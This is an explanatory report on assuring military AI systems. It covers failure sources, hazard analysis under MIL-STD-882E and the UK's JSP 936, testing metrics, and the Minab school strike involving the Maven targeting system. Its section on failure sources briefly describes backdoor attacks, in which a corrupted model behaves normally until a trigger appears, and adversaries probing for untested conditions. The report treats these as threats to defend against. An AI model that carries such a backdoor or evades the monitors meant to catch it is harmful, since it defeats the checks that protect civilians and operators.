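# Assurance and contingency planning for failures of military AI systems

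## What military AI does, how it fails and who checks it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that normally takes human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, steering a boat with nobody aboard or drafting a plan. The US Department of Defense reported 378 uses of it as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress.

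Assurance means using evidence to build justified confidence that a military AI system will do what its users require and will fail only in tolerable ways. Contingency planning prepares for the failures that still happen by setting out what signals a failure, who acts, what the system falls back to and how normal use resumes. Armed forces have long done both for aircraft and missiles. But *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report advising the US Air Force, found that existing test procedures do not translate directly to AI. Both tasks depend heavily on what the AI does, so this section starts with the kinds of system.

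### Three kinds of system

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Similar technology steers vehicles that carry no weapon. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are AI-enabled drones meant to fly alongside crewed squadrons. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) gives their forecast cost as $8.9 billion between 2025 and 2029. Autonomy is the delegation of a task to a machine, and AI is one way of getting the machine to do it, though people often use the words interchangeably. Some weapons have operated autonomously on hand-written rules alone.

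A decision-support system analyses information and recommends actions, while a person formally decides. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a plausible case in which software combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. The target then starts to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only nearby aircraft, and the software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of harm. A commander and a military lawyer weigh the result. The software does not fire anything, but it determines which targets the commander considers and what the choices look like. The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining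 intelligence data and ranking targets.

General-purpose language models are the newest type of military AI. Developers train them on enormous collections of text so that they can summarise, answer questions and write computer code. An intelligence officer might ask one to condense several hundred overnight reports into two pages. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the models' reported uses in US national security agencies. Noury (2026) reported in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* that the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their systems on its classified networks.

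The last two kinds already overlap. Maven's users work with commercial language models inside the system, so a weakness in a general-purpose chatbot can become a weakness in targeting.

### Five sources of failure

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. The National Academies give the example of a model trained without images from below-freezing weather, which will be inaccurate in the cold. Less obvious causes include dirt on a lens, a slowly changing landscape or an update to the sensor's software. These errors are dangerous because current models cannot reliably detect that an input is unfamiliar. They return an answer anyway, often in the same format and with the same apparent confidence as a good one. Changes in tactics can cause the same problem. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a system that developers reward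 for following existing doctrine and that then performs poorly against an enemy who fights irregularly.

Enemies can also cause failures deliberately by disguising objects, feeding false signals to sensors or corrupting the data from which a model learns. In a backdoor attack, the corrupted model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears during a mission. A *White paper* (2026) on transferring civilian research to defence explains that such manipulation undermines ordinary test results because an adversary can probe for conditions that testers did not cover. An error that occurred once in a thousand trials may then occur whenever the enemy wants it to. The National Academies committee judged that conventional intrusions into software and networks may be a larger risk than these attacks.

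Bad input data can cause errors even when a model works exactly as it did in testing. Heavy rain or fog may distort what a sensor records, or a database may be out of date. If a military database still lists a building as a barracks years after it became a clinic, an accurate image recogniser will correctly detect the building, but the target list will still be wrong. This kind of failure overlaps with distribution shift, because fog both degrades the signal and may be missing from the training data. The National Academies committee put accidents and attacks under one heading, "AI corruption". Separating bad input data from distribution shift is useful mainly because the repairs differ. Engineers can retrain a model, but retraining will not correct an outdated record.

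Failures can also come from users. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) notes that military users of automation have both trusted the machine blindly and rejected its advice outright. Most current concern is about blind trust. Operators check less when they are under time pressure, particularly if the software combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation, and they check least when the recommendation matches what they already expected. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add the risk of deskilling, in which people who defer to the software for long enough may lose the ability to do the assessment themselves. Rejection is also dangerous, because a correct warning doesn't protect a crew that ignores it.

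Finally, a system can stop working because it loses something it depends on. According to Toh and Ayoub, fairly basic electronic jamming easily foiled autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine. A system can also lose its supplier because the customer decides to cut off the supply, a scenario few engineers would think to put in a test plan. On February 27, 2026, after a dispute over limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Those models had not malfunctioned and were by then deeply embedded in military systems. More than six months later, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the classified work to other vendors, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters, though the Maven work had moved months earlier. He also admitted that relying on a single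 model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* later reported that the department had stopped using the company's products altogether.

### Why a learned model's failures are harder to predict

In hand-written software, a programmer writes the rules, such as one that raises an alarm if an object is moving faster than a set speed and does not answer the identification signal. A tester can read the rule, work out where it might fail and try those cases. After an accident, an investigator can often trace the fault to a particular line.

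In machine learning, a training procedure finds the rules that programmers would otherwise write. Developers show a model many examples, correct its wrong outputs, and repeat until the outputs are good enough. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An image-recognition model may have hundreds of millions of parameters and a language model billions, and most have no individual meaning that a person could check. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a Department of Defense guidebook for government testers, also separates learned models from AI that follows human-written procedures. It describes the latter as "just software" that can be tested with ordinary methods. Learned models can be more sensitive to small changes in input, and their worst cases can be more extreme.

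An average score can hide this. Suppose a vehicle detector gets 98% of its test images right, and 2% of those images show snow. The errors could be spread thinly across all conditions. But the model could also be wrong on every snow image and right on all the others, and its accuracy in a winter campaign would then be zero. Someone could look for a missing snow rule in a hand-written program, but testers of a learned model have to think of snow themselves, and then of whatever else the model might have missed.

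The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing, warns that several training runs on identical data can produce different models, so good test results for one version do not automatically carry over to its retrained replacement. Language models are also difficult to test because people use them for tasks they were not specifically trained to do. The manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature.

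Learned systems do not necessarily fail more often than hand-written software, which also surprises its programmers. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could reduce the misidentification of targets. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that older automated weapons also caused tragic accidents, but that investigators could afterwards follow the logic that produced them. With a learned model, neither predictions of its behaviour nor explanations of its failures seem dependable.

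### Three proposals

If testing alone cannot predict the failures, something has to supplement it, such as an independent security audit. This is an examination of a system's defences by people who did not build the system, do not command its use and do not depend on its approval. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits in other industries, adds two conditions. Auditors should follow a traceable process set against a recognised standard, and they should test at the level where the fault would arise, so they should test the whole system for faults of the whole system.

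In a simulated breakdown, testers introduce a failure on purpose to see how the system and its users respond. The National Academies committee suggested, for example, staging a backdoor attack to check whether the software that monitors the model detects it. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) applies the idea to suppliers, and proposes simulating the failure of one supplier, or of several together, to test whether the organisation can leave them and recover.

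A mandatory contingency plan would require a programme to prepare its response to failure in advance. According to the *White paper*, when an uncrewed vehicle loses its communications link or its confidence level drops too low, its fallback behaviour is bounded and cautious by default, and the operator regains control as soon as conditions allow.

The pairings in this table show the likely effects of each measure, inferred from how it works rather than measured.

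| Source of failure | Independent security audit | Simulated breakdown | Contingency plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error under distribution shift | Little help, beyond comparing training data with the intended theatre | Shows how users handle a wrong answer, in conditions the organisers thought of | Limits the damage if someone notices |
| Hostile manipulation | Its main purpose, though it cannot rule out a hidden trigger | Shows whether monitors catch a staged attack | Limits the damage after detection |
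| Bad input data | Can trace where data come from and how old they are | Can plant a stale record and see who catches it | Can require a second source; fails if both are stale |
| Misplaced trust by users | Almost no help | The most direct check available | Names who may overrule the system, but cannot make them doubt it |
| Loss of a network or supplier | Finds single points of dependence | Measures how long a switch takes | Strongest here, because the loss is usually obvious |

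Testers cannot try every possible backdoor trigger, so a clean audit lowers the probability of sabotage without ruling it out. A contingency plan also needs a signal to start it. A lost radio link provides one, but a model that is wrong about an unfamiliar scene but reports high confidence may not, so plans are weakest against the failures that are hardest to detect. For decision-support systems, the natural fallback is for staff to do the work by hand, but deskilling erodes their ability to do it. If nobody rehearses the plan, it could look complete on paper for years after staff have lost the skills it depends on.

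### Who checks, and who may look

The Pentagon's operational test office, whose director is known as DOT&E, oversees trials of major systems under realistic combat conditions and reports independently to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the department's adoption of AI and issues its guidance on responsible use and testing. GAO examines federal programmes for Congress and recommends changes, but cannot force departments to make them. The congressional defence committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses) write the laws that authorise and fund the military and can request reviews, including by GAO. The UK Ministry of Defence runs the British armed forces and sets its own rules for their AI.

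These bodies differ greatly in their independence from the systems they check. CDAO's *Organization* describes the office's mission as accelerating the adoption of AI, so the office promotes the technology it also oversees, and its oversight staff is small. DOT&E is more independent but is still part of the department. British policy, set out in UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, gives "risk owners", the people answerable for a given risk, the job of judging throughout a system's life whether the evidence is adequate. They are close to the facts, but also to those who want the system in service. Of the five, only GAO and the committees are outside the executive.

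Outside auditors can check a military AI system only if they can see the relevant information, which may be classified. Governments classify information by the harm its disclosure could do, and the US levels run from Confidential through Secret to Top Secret. A security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see material up to a given level. The holder must also need the particular information for the job, and some programmes restrict access further. An auditor with the right skills and a clearance may therefore still be denied access. Toh and Ayoub note that the US military's inventories of AI are secret. The National Academies committee, which the Air Force had asked to study its testing of AI, could say only that it was unaware of any classified programmes using the technology, and that this did not mean there were none.

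## Defining failure and arguing that the system is acceptable

An auditor cannot judge a military AI system until someone has written down what would count as its failure. That record comes from a hazard analysis, in which engineers and users list the ways the system could contribute to harm. They then have to argue that any risk they could not remove is acceptable. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes several definitions from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system-safety standard. The standard defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that can lead to harm, a mishap as the event that does the harm, and risk as the combination of the mishap's severity and probability.

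### From a boundary to a signature

Suppose a navy wants a small uncrewed boat to carry supplies into a harbour, using a learned model that recognises obstacles in camera images.

The analysts first draw the system's boundary by deciding what belongs to the system and what is part of its surroundings. For a boat, the narrowest boundary contains only the recognition model. A wider one adds the camera, the charts, the radio link and the sailor ashore who watches the screen. People rarely analyse what they have left outside the boundary, so if it is too narrow they can miss hazards such as an outdated chart that causes the boat to run aground.

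Then they list the hazards. Each entry should be specific enough that an engineer knows what to fix and a tester knows what to try, such as "in low sun the model misses a kayak and the boat runs it down" rather than "the model may be inaccurate". The list should cover bad data as well as bad software. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936 requires teams that use machine learning to include data failures in their hazard analysis and to report any new hazard to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system.

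The analysts rate each hazard by severity and likelihood and assign it to an owner with the authority and budget to reduce it. The owner should be a named person, not "the contractor", so that a specific individual can answer for delays. Once the owner has reduced the risk as far as is practicable, a more senior official decides whether to accept what remains. The owner should not make that decision, because owners usually want their programmes to finish on time.

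A team has finished this work when every hazard on the list has a rating with reasons, one owner, and a dated signature accepting the remaining risk for a specific version and use of the system.

### The severity and likelihood matrix

MIL-STD-882E has four categories of mishap severity. A catastrophic mishap could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability or put three or more people in hospital. A marginal one could injure someone badly enough to miss a day's work, and a negligible one would cause less harm than that. The likelihood scale runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", with a further level for hazards that designers have eliminated. Analysts look up the two ratings in a matrix to find the level of risk.

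| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under Department of Defense policy, the level of a risk determines who may accept it. A service's top acquisition official accepts high risks, the executive in charge of a group of programmes accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest. A representative of the future users must also agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. No risk in the matrix is prohibited outright, so a sufficiently senior official can accept any of them.

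Hitting a kayak would be catastrophic even if engineers improved the boat, for example by adding a second sensor, so the team can lower the risk rating only by showing that the collision will happen less often. If the team can argue that the likelihood is "remote" rather than "occasional", the risk falls from high to serious and the decision to accept it moves one level down the hierarchy. Programmes therefore have a reason to be optimistic about likelihood, which is also harder to check than severity for a learned model.

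Engineers can test a mechanical part, such as a fuel pump, by running hundreds of identical ones for thousands of hours and counting the breakdowns. The next pump off the line will probably wear out in much the same way. A learned model's past errors are a less reliable guide to its future ones, since distribution shift, retraining or an enemy can change the error rate. The errors also cluster, because boats running the same model will all struggle at the same time when the light is difficult.

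The standard already contains a partial answer, written for ordinary software. It warns that analysts cannot rely on severity and probability alone, because the probability that a single software function will fail is hard to determine and cannot be estimated from historical data. Analysts instead rate how much control the software has over the hazard. Software that steers a boat with no chance for anyone to intervene gets the most demanding category, while software that only informs an operator gets a much less demanding one. The category and the severity together determine how much design analysis and testing the software must go through.

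This is sensible for the boat but harder to justify for decision-support systems. They get lighter treatment because a person can intervene before a software error causes harm, but that is justified only if the person has other information and enough time to use it. An analyst who applies the lighter treatment should therefore list as a hazard that the operator may rely on the software for a check it does not make.

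### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is an argument that the system is acceptable despite the things that could go wrong, which are recorded in a hazard list. The argument is set out so that a sceptical reader can challenge it.

For the boat, the claim might be that it will not run down small craft in a given harbour in daylight. The argument could be that the camera model detects small craft in time for the boat to stop, that a radar detects them independently, and that the boat halts whenever the two disagree. The evidence would be sea trials, radar tests and measured stopping distances. Programmes usually have plenty of evidence but tend to lack the argument, and without it a reader cannot tell which test reports matter. Once the argument is written out, someone can ask whether heavy rain blinds the camera and the radar together. Safety engineers call such a challenge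 a defeater. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes defeaters as the established remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency of people who write a safety case to collect only the evidence that supports it.

Kapusta and colleagues organise the work for US defence programmes into three phases. For every system, their top-level claim is that, within its defined scope and for as long as it is in service, it will achieve what its users intend without introducing unacceptable risks.

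In the preparation phase, a programme describes the mission and the system, including its architecture, expected use and foreseeable misuse. It breaks the top-level claim into smaller ones and decides in advance what kinds of evidence would support each, and how reviewers will examine and accept the case. It also writes down how it will keep the case valid after fielding. If a programme leaves these decisions until the test results arrive, it can fit the claims to the results.

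In the second phase, the programme establishes assurance by repeatedly planning an assessment, carrying it out, analysing the results, making improvements and checking that they worked. It looks for hazards in early rounds and measures performance under realistic conditions in later ones. The process ends when the designated reviewers accept the case.

The last phase, maintaining assurance, continues until the system is retired. Staff watch for unfamiliar data and falling performance, control which version is running where, and investigate incidents. They reassess the system at set intervals and after any major change.

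Kapusta and colleagues also explain why one case should cover safety, security and law together. A team that tests an application for intrusions may not check whether altered sensor data could fool the model. A safety board may then approve the robot's mechanical parts without considering that the same altered data could make it move dangerously. The system would pass both reviews with this weakness undetected.

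The framework's definition of success has a weakness. A system counts as assured when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the claim and have accepted the case, but a case could produce that confidence just by being well written. The framework also lets each programme choose its reviewers and decide how much risk is acceptable, so a programme that chose easily satisfied reviewers could follow every step and learn very little.

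### What the British directive requires

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 is more specific about who decides, and it separates requirements from recommendations. Teams must define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work, demonstrate that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside them, and monitor it in use. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. For AI that advises an operator, JSP 936 recommends but does not require that teams identify the operator's other sources of information, so that they can tell how far the decision depends on the AI.

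Each use of AI gets one of five ratings for ethical risk, a category that in this directive includes physical harm and unreliability.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The large budget-holding organisation that runs the project, which may delegate the decision |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or exceptionally ministers |

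Teams rate the risk that remains when their safeguards are in place and working as intended, which is reasonable if those safeguards work. But a team could lower a severe risk to a moderate one by listing an untested human check, and the people who might have questioned the rating would then never see the file. Each safeguard that lowers a rating therefore needs its own evidence that it works. If a later budget cut removes the safeguard, the rating should go back up. The directive requires teams to repeat the assessment whenever a material change to a project alters its risk.

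In its cover note of November 2024, the ministry described the directive as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools and frameworks were still in development. It told organisations that could not comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The framework for rating ethical risk still existed only as preliminary internal guidance, so a team could look up who had to approve a major risk but had no settled method for deciding whether its own risk was major. The ministry also had no set competency profiles for AI-specific jobs, which makes it hard to show that the person who signs is qualified to do so.

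### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that ran in the Los Angeles Times in September.

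Bloomberg's account of the causes comes from officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry, who spoke anonymously about its unreleased report. Advisers to the defence secretary intended to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It was still unpublished in early December. The inquiry may also have gaps. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources in July who said that leaders had held off ordering a standard intelligence review. The findings below are therefore limited to what officials chose to tell reporters, and outsiders cannot yet check them against the documents.

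A separate fact-finding mission for the United Nations Human Rights Council reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US State Department rejected the report. Most importantly for a hazard analysis, the mission and the Pentagon's officials agree that the missiles went where the planners sent them and that the planners were wrong about what was there.

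That mistake was years old. US intelligence had listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and it had once been part of a military compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported in June that the tool was not connected to the official database US forces use to develop targets. Reviewers looked at the building several more times over the following years, but none corrected the database.

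The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, put the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

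Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials told Bloomberg, though it is not clear why they expected this. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that did such work, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials had also decided not to involve the team in planning. The team's reviews had become routine in recent years, but no rule required them.

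Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government keeps primary responsibility for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

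#### Working the strike through the steps

If the system boundary encloses only Palantir's software, Minab was not a system failure, because Maven received a record of a military site and treated it as one. Palantir's reply is correct within that boundary, and an assurance case with the same boundary could have passed without containing a false statement. A wider boundary includes the database, the analysts' unconnected tools and the staff who read the recommendations. This boundary is more useful because it contains everything that had to work for the school to survive, and the system within it failed completely.

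The severity is catastrophic. The likelihood was easier to estimate than it usually is with AI, because the hazard was an outdated record and the military had already found many of those. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some of the military's targeting data for places such as Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. In 2017 staff began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and the critical ones took more than a year. GAO had written in 2020 that the targeting database, which dates from the 1980s, had "long-standing deficiencies". Nobody has published the share of outdated records that conceal a school or a clinic, but analysts could have estimated it by re-examining a sample.

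They would then have had to choose whether to assess the risk for each target or for a whole day of strikes. Suppose one record in 2,000 is actually for a civilian building. Under the numerical likelihood levels suggested in an appendix to MIL-STD-882E, the chance of error for a single target is "remote", which makes the risk serious. Across 1,000 targets, the chance of at least one such error is about 39%, which is "frequent" and makes the risk high, so a more senior official has to sign even though the hazard is the same. For a campaign with so many strikes in a day, the whole day is the right unit.

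The officials' account looks worst on ownership. The Defense Intelligence Agency was responsible for the database, Centcom chose the targets, and Palantir supplied the software between them. Each could point to a part that belonged to somebody else. The account mentions nobody who was responsible for the combined system or who signed off on the risk of using old records at this speed. A complete entry might have looked like this.

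| Part of the entry | What it would record |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A target record is years out of date, and staff assume that Maven will flag it |
| Harm | An attack on a civilian building |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Likelihood | Estimated from a sample of records, for the whole opening day |
| Safeguard | Maven holds the target back until an analyst has compared new imagery with old and searched the unconnected tools |
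| Owner | One named Centcom officer with authority over the target list |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The commander of the campaign, in writing |

Writing down "staff assume that Maven will flag it" would have exposed the gap months before anyone loaded a missile, because whoever filled in the safeguard would have had to ask who checks the age of a record. Judging by their later statements, Palantir would have said that this was the government's job, and some of the Centcom staff would have said that Maven did it.

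#### What hindsight does not prove

That entry is easy to write in hindsight. A real list for a system as large as Maven would be long, and stale data could have been in the middle of it, with a reassuring note that analysts review the imagery. The history in Syria and North Korea shows that the hazard was foreseeable, but not that anyone would have given it the right priority.

An entry also prevents nothing unless the safeguard can stop a strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", and that the platform used to develop targets contained those alerts. This seems to conflict with the claim that staff were waiting for Maven to warn them, although both could be true of different people or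 different software. If the alerts existed, the planners lacked a rule that an alert blocks the target until somebody clears it.

Following such a rule takes time, and commanders ordered to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day might have accepted the risk to avoid the delay. In that case, the same children would have died even with a perfect hazard list, though the signed acceptance of the risk would at least have identified who made the choice.

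Even if the missing checks had been in place, they might not have identified the school. Officials were unsure whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about it. US targeting doctrine also includes an optional process called target vetting, in which staff test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Los Angeles Times reported that Centcom did vet targets before the campaign. Since the strike, Palantir has added tools to Maven that re-examine this intelligence and flag inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work said the tools have caught some anomalies, but without a count of those they overlook, this doesn't show that they would have flagged the intelligence behind the Minab strike.

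How much AI was to blame is also disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably human and unlikely to have been caused by new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* made the same case, adding that reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt the target. The later accounts are compatible with these, since they blame people's reliance on Maven and do not describe a malfunction. An outdated record could have led to the same strike without AI, but Maven helped planners process targets faster, which left less time to question each one. The case is therefore good evidence for drawing the boundary widely, though it shows little about any model's accuracy.

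### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A hazard matrix and an assurance case both depend on a definition of "acceptable". Khlaaf and Myers West object that, for AI, nobody with the standing to define the term has done so, and that people with an interest in selling or fielding the systems have defined it instead.

The argument starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. He distinguished measuring a risk, a technical task, from deciding how much risk people should bear, which in a democracy is up to the public and its representatives. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the ordinary risks of living. Engineers can use such limits to set targets for equipment. On one common scale, a safety function at the most demanding level may fail no more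 than once in 10,000 times it has to act. If every error were dangerous, a recogniser that is wrong 2% of the time would reach only the lowest level on that scale.

Military AI has no agreed limit of this kind. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers and their supporters have used talk of an arms race with China to justify looser limits, and that corporate secrecy and military classification together hide the choice of limits from scrutiny. They also complain that AI companies have adopted the term "safety case" without the part that made it useful. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a limit somebody else has already set, and it can hardly fail if the developer also sets that limit.

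Much in the American and British documents supports this objection. The framework by Kapusta and colleagues sets no level of acceptable risk, and five of its seven authors work for CDAO, the Pentagon office that exists to speed up AI adoption. JSP 936 lets risk owners inside the ministry decide whether the evidence is adequate. MIL-STD-882E has a risk matrix, but it mostly determines how senior the person who accepts a risk must be.

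The best reply is that officials can make a defensible decision without a universal number by comparing the system with whatever it replaces. The UK Ministry of Defence allows a team replacing older technology or human judgement with AI to try to show that the risk is no greater than before. Suppose that staff with the old tools misclassify one target in 500. A system that does worse has failed, and the people who want to field it cannot choose a more lenient threshold, because the threshold comes from the record of past operations. The laws of war add duties that don't depend on an error rate. The UN mission faulted the United States for not doing everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and a low average error rate would not have excused that failure.

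Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a yardstick, arguing that AI fails in ways that differ unpredictably from human failure. This is a strong objection to comparing averages. A system could make fewer mistakes than analysts do and still make some that no analyst would, such as taking an ambulance for a missile launcher because of a shadow. The objection is weaker against a hazard-by-hazard comparison, in which a team has to match the old performance separately on stale records, bad weather and deliberate deception. The practical difficulty is that a team can compare only the hazards it has thought of.

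The comparison also has to account for volume. If staff used to approve 100 targets a day and got one in 1,000 wrong, they made a mistake about every ten days. If software lets them approve 1,000 a day at the same error rate, they make about one mistake a day. The risk per target is unchanged, but ten times as many people die by mistake in a given period. A fair comparison therefore has to use the total harm expected over a campaign, though few people running programmes that promise speed will want to present it that way.

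Past practice may also have been unacceptable. After a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up the civilian-harm units that Hegseth later cut, which suggests it considered the existing standard inadequate. Matching past performance is a reasonable minimum, but someone still has to decide whether that is enough.

Khlaaf and Myers West make the stronger argument about who should set the limit. A programme that sets its own limit after seeing its test results can always pass. An official outside the programme could instead set a limit for each serious hazard before testing starts and record the reasons, and anyone who wanted to loosen it later would have to sign for the change. The public would still have no say in a classified limit, but the programme would find it much harder to change the limit unnoticed.

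## Testing: how much evidence is enough

The argument for the harbour supply boat depends on the claim that it will not run down small craft, and most of the evidence for that has to come from tests. The team cannot test every situation, so it has to decide which conditions to sample, what to measure, how many trials to run, how many of those to simulate, and what to repeat when the software changes. As with the limit on failures, it should settle these choices in writing before the first trial.

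Two Pentagon documents guide US testing of military AI. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on testing a system while engineers are still designing it. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 sets rules for operational testing, in which ordinary military users try the system under conditions close to combat. The manual excludes generative AI and the guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so neither covers a language model that helps choose targets.

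### Which conditions to sample

The guidebook lists dozens of factors that could affect an autonomous vehicle, including temperature, cloud, sun angle, currents, vegetation, bystanders, wildlife and enemy actions. It puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. For example, fifteen factors with five possible values each give about 30 billion combinations, and testing one every second would take more than 950 years.

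Combinatorial testing is one way to reduce the number of trials. Testers choose a set of trials in which every pair of values from different factors, such as low sun and choppy water, occurs together at least once. For 15 factors with five values each, fewer than 100 trials are enough. These trials will expose a failure that needs two conditions, but they could miss one that needs three, such as low sun, choppy water and a dark kayak.

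The guidebook recommends running large batches of cheap trials to find where the system's performance starts to break down, then running the expensive ones there, since testers learn very little from a case that the system is sure to pass or fail. This is an efficient way to find faults, but the failure rate in trials that testers chose for their difficulty is not an estimate of the failure rate in service. That estimate requires a random sample of the conditions the boat will meet. A programme needs both kinds of trial and should report them separately.

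Someone other than the developer should hold part of the data. Under the manual, developers use one set of examples to train the model, a second to adjust its settings, and a third, which they share with the testers, to check the finished product. Operational testers use a fourth set that the developers never see, which shares no examples with the others and includes unfamiliar conditions and the possibility of faulty inputs. A developer who knew these examples could keep adjusting the model until it passed them, and the score would then be little evidence of how the model handles new ones. The manual also suggests judging whether the test data are adequate by how much they differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where the system will operate.

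A good sample can still go out of date because people find new uses for equipment. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which aircrews later learned to use against moving vehicles. A crew can judge whether such an improvisation is working. An autonomous system may have nobody aboard to do so, and its test results cover only the original use.

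### What to measure

Suppose a detector searches images of 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers. It finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles, which makes 99 false alarms.

| Measure | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 98.9% |
| Recall | Share of the real launchers that it finds | 90% |
| Precision | Share of the flagged vehicles that are launchers | 48% |

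More than half of this detector's target list is wrong, even though the detector is almost 99% accurate. A detector that never flagged anything would be exactly 99% accurate. The manual requires a programme's test strategy to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, along with others that suit the mission. Precision matters most to the people in wrongly flagged vehicles, and recall to the troops within range of the launchers.

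All of these measures describe the model alone. The guidebook separates such measures of performance from measures of effectiveness, which show whether the whole system does its job. For the boat, a measure of performance might be the share of kayaks that the camera model recognises, and a measure of effectiveness might be how often the supplies arrive without a collision. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that performance may not correlate directly with effectiveness and recommends revising the measures as testing goes on. That is sensible as long as the team records each revision before it runs the trials it will assess with the new measure.

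The manual also requires testers to find out whether users can predict what the system will do, both within and outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. For the staff who prepared the Minab strike, one useful measure would have been how often they noticed an outdated record that testers had planted.

#### Maven's accuracy

The best-known public accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The report was about the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had helped develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes that history.

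The two percentages are hard to interpret without a published test design. With 50 test images, the 95% confidence interval for Maven's score would run from about 46% to 74%, while with 1,000 it would run from 57% to 63%. The percentages also do not show whether Maven's errors were missed vehicles or false alarms, or how they varied with the weather. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that an earlier Maven algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after its combat trials began. The difference between the scores does not show that Maven got worse, because the two tests probably used different images and categories.

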